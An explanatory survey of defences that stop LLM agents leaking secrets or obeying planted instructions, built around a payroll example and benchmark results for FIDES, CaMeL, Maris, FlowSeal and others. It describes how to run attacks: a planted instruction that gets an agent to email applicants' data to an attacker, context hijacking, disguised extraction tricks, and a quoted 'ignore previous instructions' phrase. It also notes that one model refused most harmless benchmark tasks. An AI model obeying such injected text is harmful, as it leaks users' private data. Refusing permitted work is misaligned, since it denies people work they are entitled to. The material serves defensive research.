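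Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and all label checks on, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on, but the LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison with the 18 is uneven. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The agent could mark data as trusted in the code it wrote, and without this option, one model's completed runs fell from 36 to 30. The test measured resistance to planted instructions in a bank account, so it gives little evidence about what agents would withhold from each other.

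### The wage rule in four forms

Rules for agents today mostly take one of four forms. The table shows the wage rule in each.

| Form | The wage rule | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The pay table has the label {Payroll: personnel}. The quarterly total has {Payroll: personnel, manager}. | Reader lists and an approved program for calculating totals |
| Capabilities on single values | The value 123,000 carries the record "source: team total; readers: manager". The messaging tool may send it only to a listed reader. | A correct record for each value and a policy for each tool |
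| Data-flow rule over queries | A wage reply must equal three times the summed monthly pay of at least five people on the same team. | A database that correctly records employees, teams and pay |
| Plain language | "Project managers may know their team's total wage cost for budgeting, but not what anyone earns." | Someone or something that interprets the sentence consistently |

Labels give the most uniform protection, because one rule covers every calculation and destination. But they don't describe the calculation. The quarterly total gets its wider label because Payroll trusts the program that calculates it. If that program accepts any list of names, someone could request the "total" for Eva alone and receive her pay with a label that lets the project-manager agent read it.

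A capability here is a record attached to a value that shows where the value came from and who may receive it, which differs from the meaning in Hardy's remedy. Girrens and Wang explain that systems such as CaMeL use these records in a separate policy for each tool. The messaging tool's policy could require both that the recipient is a permitted reader and that the figure came from the approved calculation. Such policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but they have to be correct for every tool. If the company adds a tool for publishing status reports and its policy doesn't check the readers, the team's total could end up in a public report.

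The third form comes from Columbia University. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, write rules about which database rows may contribute to a result. One of their examples lets a tax agent release receipt data only in figures that combine more than one user's receipts. A wage rule in the same language could look like this:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Pay SINK WageReplies
CONSTRAINT UNIQUE Pay.team
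  AND COUNT(DISTINCT Pay.employee) >= 5
  AND WageReplies.cost = 3 * SUM(Pay.monthly)
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

SOURCE names the table the data come from, and SINK names the table they go into, which the system uses to answer wage requests. The database checks the CONSTRAINT for each new row and removes any row that fails. The team's total passes because it includes five people's pay. The breakdown by role fails because the lead's figure includes only Eva's pay and each of the other figures includes only two people's.

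Each line prevents a different mistake. Without the last line of the constraint, the agent could ask for the highest salary on the team and get Eva's 12,000. The database compares all five rows to find that number, so a rule that only counted people would allow it. Without REQUIRED, the agent could read the pay table first and then type 12,000 into the reply with a second query, and the rule wouldn't apply because that query never uses the pay table. Even the full rule protects only the cost column, so an agent could write Eva's pay in a comments column if the reply table has one.

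A database may carry out the same query in several ways, and the result of a check shouldn't depend on which one it chooses. Summers and Wu give an example in which simply counting the inputs yields four under one plan and three under an equivalent one. Their rules therefore use a standard list of the row combinations behind each result. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) had already taken this approach in the first version of the language. The checks add almost no delay. In an example from DAPLab, the Columbia group behind the project, a query took 100 milliseconds without a rule and 100.11 with one.

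Data Flow Control's main limitation is that it was built to check one database query at a time. An agent could copy the pay table into an intermediate table and then into a reply, which DAPLab lists as an unsolved problem. The system also doesn't yet handle some queries, such as those that subtract one set of rows from another. *Environment Steering* (2026) applies the same rules to the agent's wider environment. One of its policies, for scenarios from *AgentLeak*, lets an agent reveal private data only if it belongs to the agent's own user.

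Plain language is the easiest form to write, and the plain-language version of the wage rule is the only one in the table that mentions a purpose. But something has to interpret it, and one option is to translate it into a formal rule in advance. Zhou and Zhang describe tools that generate checking code or extract logical rules from policy documents, which they note work only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. For example, a tool might turn "what anyone earns" into a ban on the salary column and miss bonuses.

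The other option is to have a language model judge each case. DAPLab gave two leading models ten database queries, five of which broke a tax rule, and asked whether each one broke it. Neither model scored above 50% in any setting, and GPT-5.5 got 50% by rejecting every query. The test is very small, and DAPLab is promoting an alternative. The models also couldn't see which rows had contributed to each result, so they might do better at judging an ordinary message.

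The forms can be combined. A data-flow rule can use a language model to judge one condition, such as whether a receipt is for a meal, while the database handles the rest. *Environment Steering* notes that the check then always takes place and only the model's answer is uncertain.

### What the rules leave open

None of the four versions fully defines what counts as individual pay. Labels would cover the sentence "Eva earns twice as much as Ben". The query rule would cover it only if the database returned it as a wage reply, and a model reading the plain-language version could decide either way.

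Somebody also has to choose the minimum team size, which is five here. On a team of two, Ben could subtract his own pay from the total and find his colleague's. A minimum of three would prevent that, but two colleagues who compared their pay could still work out the third person's. A higher minimum protects people better but leaves more small teams without a budget figure.

"Manager" is unclear too. The label names the project-manager agent, but that agent may pass the budget to a helper agent or show it to the person it works for. Under Myers and Liskov's rules, the helper and the person must each be on Payroll's list or have authority to act for someone who is. The plain sentence appears to include the human manager but doesn't mention helpers.

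The purpose is harder to enforce. A formal rule could allow only requests whose purpose field is set to "budgeting", but the project-manager agent fills in that field itself, and no label can show what the agent does with the total afterwards.

Someone also has to provide the labels. In Girrens and Wang's design, the company that deploys the agents sets the labels' order and the policy for each tool, and the security guarantees depend on it doing this correctly. Payroll can label a whole database table with one decision. Free text is harder to label, because an email saying that Eva's raise takes her to 12,000 arrives without a label. If unlabelled text counts as public, as in LLMbda, the personnel agent may forward the email to anyone. If unlabelled text counts as top secret, every document that quotes the email becomes top secret too.

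Labelling text by its source avoids both extremes. Payroll could decide once that everything in its mailbox carries the label {Payroll: personnel}. The email about Eva's raise would then be labelled correctly, but an invitation to the payroll department's summer party would get the same label.

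## How is the policy enforced when agents exchange messages?

The labels on the pay table protect the data only if a program, the reference monitor, checks them. The monitor has to cover every route by which data can leave the agent, including tool calls, shared files and logs.

### One message through the monitor

Suppose the personnel agent reads the pay table and drafts the reply "The team's wage cost is 123,000". The monitor then works through five steps.

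1. It labels the sources. A small program around the database tool attaches {Payroll: personnel} to the pay table as the agent reads it.
2. It carries the labels through the model. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt shaped which words of a reply, so the draft gets the combined label of everything in the conversation.
3. It identifies the recipients. A direct message has one, while a message to a group chat goes to everyone in the chat.
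4. It checks the rule, which is that every recipient must be on the label's list of readers.
5. It sends the message, reduces it or blocks it.

Here the monitor blocks the draft because Payroll's label doesn't list the project-manager agent. The company wants to send this figure, but the label can't show whether the model wrote a total or copied somebody's salary. The approved totalling program could output 123,000 with the wider label {Payroll: personnel, manager}. But if the model has the pay table in its conversation and writes the figure into a message itself, the message gets the table's label again.

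### One secret can label everything

Once a personnel agent has read the pay table, everything it writes inherits the table's restriction, so it can't even tell the project-manager agent the date of the office party. This problem is called over-tainting, and programs written in LLMbda avoid it by forking a conversation. The label also spreads between agents. If the personnel agent sends a restricted message to a payroll assistant, whatever the assistant writes next is restricted too.

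Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured how label checks affected GPT-4o's completion of AgentDojo tasks. Across four settings, a simple agent that kept all its data in one conversation completed an average of 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. In the setting based on the workplace chat program Slack, completion fell from 93% to 20%. Most of these losses came from trust labels, but secrecy labels spread in the same way.

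The Microsoft paper describes a remedy by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. If someone asks for the date of the party, the model can answer again without the pay table in its prompt, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label. This "permissive propagation" needs extra computation, and it doesn't help when the reply depends on the secret, as the wage total does.

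The other remedy is to keep restricted data out of the conversation in the first place.

### FIDES

In FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers built, a conversation starts out labeled public and trusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can also hide single fields, so the model might see an email's date but not its text.

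If Payroll had approved a totalling tool, the personnel agent could handle the wage request as follows:

1. The model asks for the pay table. FIDES stores the table and replies with the name `pay_0`.
2. The model calls the totalling tool on `pay_0`. FIDES fills in the real table when it runs the tool, then stores the result, 123,000, as `total_0` with the wider label.
3. The model asks to send `total_0` to the project-manager agent. FIDES checks that no untrusted text influenced this request and that everyone who can read the channel may also read `total_0`. It then sends the figure.

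No salary ever enters the conversation, so the agent can still announce the office party.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES passes the text to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. If the main model needs the answer to choose its next step, it can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and read only that. For example, the answer might be whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction or a salary, so a policy can let the main model read it, but many such answers together could still reveal a salary.

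The table compares FIDES with two simpler designs, all using GPT-4o. Completion rates are measured without attacks and averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers think AgentDojo misjudged.

| Design | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the conversation | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
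| Variables that no model can inspect | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

All three designs stopped every attack once the checks were on, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under the same rules. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the simple design grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Hiding data also reduced task completion, because GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables or called tools it didn't need. The paper's introduction reports a drop of 6.3% with checks off, but the GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points. The smaller figure probably comes from the tests with o1.

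The zero in the "checks on" column depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so their labels had no gaps, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text. In the tests, the system also enforced secrecy rules, but it hid data only when the data was untrusted, never because it was secret. The design therefore allows the three steps for the wage request, but the researchers didn't test them.

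FIDES gives a weaker guarantee than LLMbda. It stops an agent from sending secret data directly, but it doesn't stop implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of tool calls reveals a secret. The FIDES researchers argue that preventing implicit flows would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after an agent has read a secret.

Most of the unfinished tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. People often delegate work this way, but FIDES treats a genuine bill and a forged one alike, as untrusted text. An agent can also follow the rules and still judge badly. When asked to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious, the agent changed it because one amount was high, without reading the description. FIDES allowed this because the amount was trusted data.

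### CaMeL and the boundary between agents

FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. CaMeL, another design from 2025, has a planning model write the whole plan first, as a short program. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Planted text can change a value or affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

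In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the protection CaMeL gives a single agent holds when one agent calls another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. One database record contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

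The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted text as a trusted instruction. The agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes between agents.

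They also prove that the problem arises in any system where at least two agents form a hierarchy, one of them uses a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask agents to pass results along. If the tool-using agent has an agent below it, a user can ask the tool-using agent to turn the tool's result into an instruction for the lower agent. If it has an agent above it, the higher agent can ask for the result and then use it to write a second request. In both cases, untrusted data ends up in a request that an agent trusts.

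Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts. The planning model of the receiving agent reads the message but can't see the contents of the variables. The wage request might look like this:

```
personnel_agent(
  message="Return the quarterly wage cost of the team in 'team'.",
  variables={"team": team_from_project_file},
)
```

The interpreter ensures that no part of the message depends on a tool's output and that each variable keeps its record of where it came from and who may receive it. If a supplier has planted "get everyone's pay by name" in the project file, that text can reach the personnel agent only inside `team`, where that agent's planning model won't read it.

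Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases for each model and design.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL / CaMeL in each agent / Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks, same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
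| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 91.1% / 84.4% / 84.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its completion rates cover only the other 45.

Ordinary CaMeL accounts for nearly all of the improvement in security. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745. That probably understates its value, because AgentDojo's attacks were originally designed for single agents, and the job-applicant test shows what an attacker can do by targeting the boundary between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss of completed tasks modest, which is fair for the two strongest models, but GPT-4.1 completed about a third fewer tasks than it did with ordinary CaMeL.

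GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without protection, and adding Multi-CaMeL reduced its task completion by 20.6 points. For a model like this, the protection is worth that loss only if real attackers are better than the benchmark's. They may well be, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

Most tasks failed because the agent had to plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary. Agents also sometimes returned data for the wrong period or machine, and the calling agent's program continued without detecting the error. Similarly, a project-manager agent might put last quarter's wage cost into next quarter's budget.

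### Obeying planted instructions and keeping secrets

The zeros for Multi-CaMeL show only that planted instructions never added an action to an agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every test without a security policy, so the zeros don't show that agents kept secrets. If the project-manager agent asked for the whole pay table and the personnel agent's plan was to send it, Multi-CaMeL in this configuration would send it, and Eva's pay would leak even though no planted text had changed the plan.

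To protect secrets, the company has to add a policy on who may receive which data. Multi-CaMeL supports such policies, and its second rule lets them work across agents because the restriction on the pay table stays attached when the table moves. The tests did not measure how well these policies work or how many tasks they would block.

Even with a policy, some information could escape. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL tracks conditions. It avoids the leak through repeated restarts because it doesn't restart failed programs. Its guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one agent above it. Peers that message each other freely or share a memory would need an extended version, which nobody has yet built or proved secure.

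### Results that outlive a request

Labels also have to stay attached to data that an agent saves in memory. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves an invoice from an email on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's bank account, the danger appears only on Tuesday, when nobody is looking at the email any more.

The SPA system stores each result with its label and shows later planning models only a description of it. Suppose the personnel agent saves the figure 123,000 on Monday as "team wage cost, next quarter", and the contractor's agent asks about labour costs on Tuesday. The planning model, given only this description, may write a plan to send the figure. Before any step runs, a separate program checks the whole plan against the stored labels and rejects it because the contractor isn't a permitted reader. The descriptions need careful wording,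 since an entry called "Eva's severance pay" would itself reveal sensitive information.

SPA doesn't give the planning model the reason a plan failed or let it try again. Otherwise, the model could revise an unsafe plan a little at a time until one version passed.

Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to tasks that run over several requests. With the checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The agent still retrieved the stored, labelled result it needed in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without checks, but it completed only 35.3% of tasks, down from 62.5%. The main reason was the same as in the single-request tests described earlier. Hiding stored data from the planning model reduces over-tainting, but it can't help when the task is to act on an untrusted invoice. The tests also used only one agent with its own memory, not a memory shared by several agents like those described earlier, where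 restricted facts reached the wrong users.

### Monitors inside agent frameworks

CaMeL and SPA require developers to build agents in a particular way. *Safeguard-by-Development* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead adds monitors to AutoGen and LangGraph, two software frameworks that companies already use to connect agents. Adding the system, called Maris, to three existing applications required changes to only 10 to 15 lines of code in each, plus a file of rules.

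Each rule specifies a sender, a recipient, the forbidden data and an action. The wage rule could prohibit individual salaries in messages from the personnel agent to the project-manager agent and have Maris mask any it finds. Other rules can cover group messages and exchanges with tools, users or the language model itself. When a message matches a rule's sender and recipient, a separate model running on the company's own computers lists any forbidden data in it. Maris then blocks the message, replaces the data with placeholders, or lets the message through with a warning.

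Cui and colleagues tested a hospital system that contacts patients, a supply-chain adviser and a travel-booking system. In some tests, a compromised agent or tool only recorded what it received, while in others the attacker also planted requests for data. Attackers obtained restricted data in 81% to 100% of queries without Maris and in none with it. The agents still completed at least 95% of tasks when Maris was in place.

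The high leak rates without Maris are partly due to how the frameworks work. In AutoGen's flexible mode, every agent receives every message, so a compromised planning agent in the hospital system only had to keep the patient records it was already sent. Blocking names, ages and phone numbers on that route is a large and easy improvement. The tests are weaker evidence that Maris would catch disguised data, because the attackers tried to get information from the agents but did not try to fool the detector. Zero leaks in a 50-query test is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

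Maris checks the content of a message, while FIDES tracks where that content came from. Maris would avoid over-tainting by letting the personnel agent announce the office party even after it had read the pay table. But it would protect the sentence "Eva earns twice as much as Ben" only if its detector classified the sentence as pay data. The checks are also slow. They took about four to five seconds per message in the two larger applications, and added 41 seconds to an average query in the hospital system and 81 seconds in the travel system.

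### Can a model guard the data it works with?

Many defences leave the decision to share data entirely to a model, either by adding privacy rules to the agent's instructions or by having another model review its messages. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested five such defences. In one scenario, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it.

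The strictest-looking defence told the agent to follow a fixed procedure. Whenever it received a request for information, it had to check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent and wait for his reply. An automated search had refined these instructions against earlier attacks, which now obtained only 2% to 3% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues then designed three attacks that don't look like requests for information:

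- Emily creates a shared page and invites the agent to fill in its section.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones.
- Emily asks by email for a one-word confirmation, while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

The second attack would work on the pay table too. A peer could list ten possible salaries for Eva and ask the personnel agent to tidy up the list.

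The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked under each attack and how often agents completed harmless tasks that required no private information.

| Defence | Shared page | Deleting false entries | Two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consent rules in the instructions | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Fixed procedure in the instructions | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
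| Instruction to consider privacy norms | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Second model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The fixed procedure leaked more than the simpler rules it replaced, apparently because the agent applied it only to messages it recognised as requests. The second model did no better overall and blocked most of the harmless work. A separate model therefore doesn't necessarily enforce the policy better, especially if it is given only the outgoing text and no information about which records the agent has read.

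FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, uses ordinary code to intercept every tool call and track which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to someone who isn't on the owner's list, the code sends those records and the proposed text to an isolated model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model also makes mistakes, but it never receives Emily's request, and she can't prevent the check by disguising it.

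In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent protected by PrivacyChecker, another model-based defence. PrivacyChecker only advises the agent, which can write the data anyway. PrivacyChecker also judged the message partly by the attacker's description of it. FlowSeal leaked nothing in this test.

Shim and colleagues also removed FlowSeal's parts one at a time. Without the intercepting code, leakage in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. When they replaced the checking model with a rule that blocked everything, leakage was only 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, leakage was 24.9%. FlowSeal therefore needs both the code, which ensures the check happens, and the model, which distinguishes harmless messages from harmful ones. Its security proof assumes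 that the model never wrongly outputs "safe".

FlowSeal also withholds too much. In another test, peers made legitimate requests for private data and the owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal's agent delivered the data only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the four other defences in this test, mostly because it asked for consent less often. The 72.4% in the table doesn't reflect this problem because those tasks didn't require any private data.

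The agents in these tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of 2026. Stronger models may detect an attack in a shared page more often, which could make the gap between the defences much smaller. A check that always runs remains useful because stronger models would still be judging a request from text that the attacker wrote.

Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They describe its available version as a notebook built on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developing agents. They also claim that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but according to the Microsoft paper, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. FIDES might stop the deletion attack. If the agent had read Mark's records, its choice of entries to delete would carry their label, and FIDES could block the deletion because Emily can read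 the page. This would work only if the policy treated deleting an entry as a way of sending information, which the policy's designers could easily overlook.

### When the recipient belongs to someone else

All these systems assume that one organisation controls the monitors. Multi-CaMeL can preserve a restriction between agents because its interpreter runs all of them. But if the personnel agent sends a contractor the value 123,000 with the label {Payroll: personnel, manager, contractor}, the contractor's software may ignore or delete the label. Attestation can show that the contractor's computer loaded software that enforces labels, but only if the contractor agrees to run such software.

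Trust labels are easier to handle across this boundary than secrecy labels. The personnel agent can treat everything from the contractor as untrusted, whatever its label, without the contractor's help. Once data has been sent, however, keeping it secret depends on the recipient, so the sender can enforce secrecy only before sending it.

Data can also leave the company through an agent's own language model, if that model runs on another company's servers. If the personnel agent puts the pay table into a prompt for an outside model, the salaries have left the company before any monitor checks the reply. Cui and colleagues count such providers as possible eavesdroppers, which is why Maris can check messages to the model and runs its detector locally. FIDES assumes that attackers can't see what goes to the model.

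Payroll should therefore apply a stricter test to outside recipients than to internal ones. If it adds the project-manager agent to the figure's label, the company can still check that agent's next message. The company can't check what the contractor's agent sends, so Payroll should add that agent only if the figure could acceptably reach anyone the contractor might share it with.

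## How can agents cooperate without handing over the underlying data?

Strict noninterference forbids the correct reply to the wage request, and even a rounded total or a yes-or-no answer about the budget. It allows only replies that would be the same whatever the team earned, which are useless for drawing up a budget. The company therefore needs declassification, and the hard part is releasing the total without also allowing other wage data to leak.

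### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands (2005), in *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification*, sort such releases by four questions: what information the system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. The payroll manager could answer them for the wage total like this:

| Question | Answer for the wage total | What could happen if nobody answers it |
|---|---|---|
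| What? | Three times the summed monthly pay of all five people | An agent asks for the "total" of Eva alone |
| Who? | Payroll, and never the agent that asks | Text planted in a supplier's offer widens the release |
| Where? | From the approved totalling program to the project-manager agent | The model types a salary into a message itself |
| When? | After Payroll approves, until the budget round closes | An agent reuses last year's approval |

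An agent's permission to share data has to be valid at the moment it sends the data. Zhou and Zhang point out that someone may withdraw an approval while the approved message is still waiting in a queue.

### Disclosure contracts

MNC, the protocol that defines minimum necessary information in a testable way, writes most of these answers into a contract attached to each disclosure. The application or its policy authority issues the contract, so the receiving agent can't choose its own terms. MNC sends the lowest-risk candidate message that is sufficient and complies with the contract.

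In Xu and colleagues' scheduling example, one agent knows why a person is unavailable, while a coordinating agent only needs a meeting time. The contract names scheduling as the purpose and the coordinator as the recipient. It permits two fields: whether a slot is feasible and which slot was selected. It expires after one turn and forbids forwarding the data or storing it in memory.

A reference monitor checks the contract before the message goes out, and again whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve it. Anything an agent derives from the message inherits the contract and may tighten it but never loosen it:

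F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ.

Here F is the set of permitted fields, φ is the set of places the data may go next, ℓ is the expiry time, and μ is 1 if agents may store the data and 0 if they may not. Marked symbols refer to the derived message. If the wage total expires on Friday, a summary that the project-manager agent writes from it on Tuesday must expire by Friday.

One extension records earlier disclosures, adds the extra risk from each new message to a running total, and stops sharing when the total reaches a limit. A second extension, for cases where no candidate message is safe enough, passes the private calculation to a trusted broker that returns only an authorised result, or else asks the user or sends nothing.

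### What a calendar gives away

The paper gives no figures for the scheduling example, so these are invented. A working week has 40 one-hour slots. Ben has dialysis from 9:00 to 13:00 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and is free for the other 28 hours. His company employs 1,000 people. Ten of them have this dialysis timetable, and 20 others are away during the same 12 hours because they work part-time. The remaining 970 are also busy for 12 hours, but at random times. Before any message arrives, the coordinator would give Ben a 1% chance of being on dialysis.

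| What Ben's agent sends | What the coordinator learns | Chance that Ben is on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Full calendar | Every appointment and its reason | 100% |
| List of free slots | Whether he is free in each of the 40 hours | 33% |
| One free slot picked at random, Tuesday at 14:00 | That he is free in that hour | 1.4% |
| His earliest free slot, Monday at 13:00 | That he is also busy all Monday morning | 29% |

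The list of free slots contains no medical information, but only 30 employees have Ben's pattern and ten of them are on dialysis. A single random slot reveals far less. Someone with Ben's pattern would propose Tuesday at 14:00 with a probability of 1/28. For the 970 others the probability is 1/40, since they might be busy then. The coordinator's estimate becomes

(10/28) / (30/28 + 970/40) ≈ 1.4%.

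Proposing the earliest slot leaks almost as much as sending the whole list. All 30 people with Ben's pattern would answer "Monday at 13:00", but only about four of the other 970 would, because few of them are busy for exactly the first four hours of the week. This gives 10/34, or about 29%. The contract's two fields allow either message, so whoever writes the candidate messages must also decide how the agent picks a slot.

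One slot may not suit everybody, and then the coordinator has to ask again. Each further answer reveals a little more about Ben's week.

### Measuring what internal messages reveal

Xu and colleagues measure leakage by how much better an attacker guesses the secret after seeing the agents' messages, tool calls, logs and memory:

excess accuracy = accuracy with the final output and internal data − accuracy with the final output alone.

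If an attacker guesses people's reasons correctly 40% of the time from the meeting time alone and 70% of the time when it also sees the internal messages, the excess is 30 percentage points. The excess leaves out the first 40% because the meeting time itself reveals some information, which no protocol for internal messages can prevent.

The measure can miss a leak, though. The list of free slots raises the probability that Ben is on dialysis from about 1% to 33%, but the best guess is still "no dialysis". That guess is right for 990 of the 1,000 employees with or without the list, so the excess accuracy is zero. Xu and colleagues also record changes in the probability that an attacker assigns to the truth, which would reveal this leak, but their main results use accuracy.

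The experiments used 200 negotiation scenarios from *MAGPIE*, run on each of three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the highest excess accuracy among five attackers. Its last column comes from a separate test in which every method sent the same text and agents then tried to forward, log, store or retrieve it against the rules.

| Method | Tasks completed | Excess accuracy | Forbidden later uses that succeeded |
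|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Rewrite messages as short receipts | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
| Reference monitor alone | 40.2% | 24.6 points | 0.8% |
| MNC with contracts | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with contracts and a risk budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with contracts, a budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |

MNC's advantage is that it combines message rewriting with a monitor. Short messages account for most of the fall in leakage, but rewriting did nothing to stop an agent from storing a message. Nearly all of the control over later use comes from the monitor, though agents still sent far too much when it was used alone.

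The rise in completed tasks is harder to explain. Contracts restrict what agents do with a message after it arrives, so agents using them shouldn't complete more tasks than agents sending equally short messages without them. Until someone repeats the test with stronger models, the privacy result is more credible than the task-completion result.

The broker helped when a task needed something derived from private data. In 400 cases that included many such tasks, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With the broker, agents completed 80.4% and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%. In the *MAGPIE* scenarios, however, coordinators often failed to use the broker's reply in their plans. The broker also sees the private data, so the data's owner has to trust the broker.

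Contracts alone used 23% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than sharing everything, because the messages were shorter. With the budget and broker added, agents used 26% more tokens than with full sharing and took 41% longer. The human work is probably a larger burden, since someone has to write candidate messages for every kind of task, and a test of whether a message contains enough information. Letting the model write the final message also caused errors. In a test of 50 live scenarios, agents succeeded 64% of the time when the model wrote the message, and every time when ordinary code assembled it from the permitted fields.

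### Keeping the data away from the agent that talks to outsiders

MNC controls what an agent can send out when it has access to the secret, whereas *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the secret from the agent that talks to outsiders. It uses two language models. The first reads the user's task and all of their data, then selects the fields the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and sees only those fields. The outsider's messages never reach the first model, so they can't influence the selection. If a doctor's office asks for something the selection left out, the system asks the user.

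AirGapAgent protects against "context hijacking", in which an outsider invents a situation where sharing would be proper. In one attack, a restaurant's agent claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the user's agent revealed the user's age. A single Gemini Ultra model withheld 94% of the private data when the outsider just asked for it, but only 45% under attack. With AirGapAgent, the share fell from 97.2% to 96.7%. The design also raised the share that GPT-4 withheld under attack from 31% to 87%. GPT-4's result was lower than Gemini Ultra's because the design's first model had already let some private fields through.

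This protection made the agents less helpful. Without an attack, Gemini Ultra shared 99% of the data required for a task when used alone, but 89% when used as an AirGapAgent. The design also needs a precise task. When the user's instruction named only a general area, such as "recommendations", rather than a specific task, such as choosing a film, the average share of private data withheld fell from 97% to 69%. Gemini Ultra produced the labels for what was private, which people then checked, so its own scores may be too high.

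The budget needs the sum of the five salaries, so a filter that passes or blocks whole fields would not work for the wage request. It could only give the agent all five salaries or none.

### Agent firewalls

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the filter with one that can also make data less specific. This "data abstraction firewall" sits between the user's records and the user's agent. It turns a home address into "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". It applies rules that a model derived from earlier conversations, and it has no access to the outsider's messages or the agent's query. A version for payroll could turn the pay table into the figure 123,000 before the personnel agent sees anything.

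A second firewall handles incoming messages in three steps:

1. A language model converts the outsider's text into a fixed set of fields, such as dates, room type and price per night.
2. Ordinary code deletes every field or value that the specification doesn't allow.
3. The code replaces names with labels. If an attacker calls a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the agent sees only "hotel_3".

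Planted text may fool the model in the first step, but it still has to get past the code. In one test, an outsider's request for prescription details as a "medical compatibility check" disappeared because the specification had no field for it. A demand for everyone's pay by name "for the audit" would also disappear if the wage protocol had fields only for the team and the quarter.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the firewalls reduced the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate the agent from 60.4% to 3.4%. The quality of travel plans mostly stayed the same or improved.

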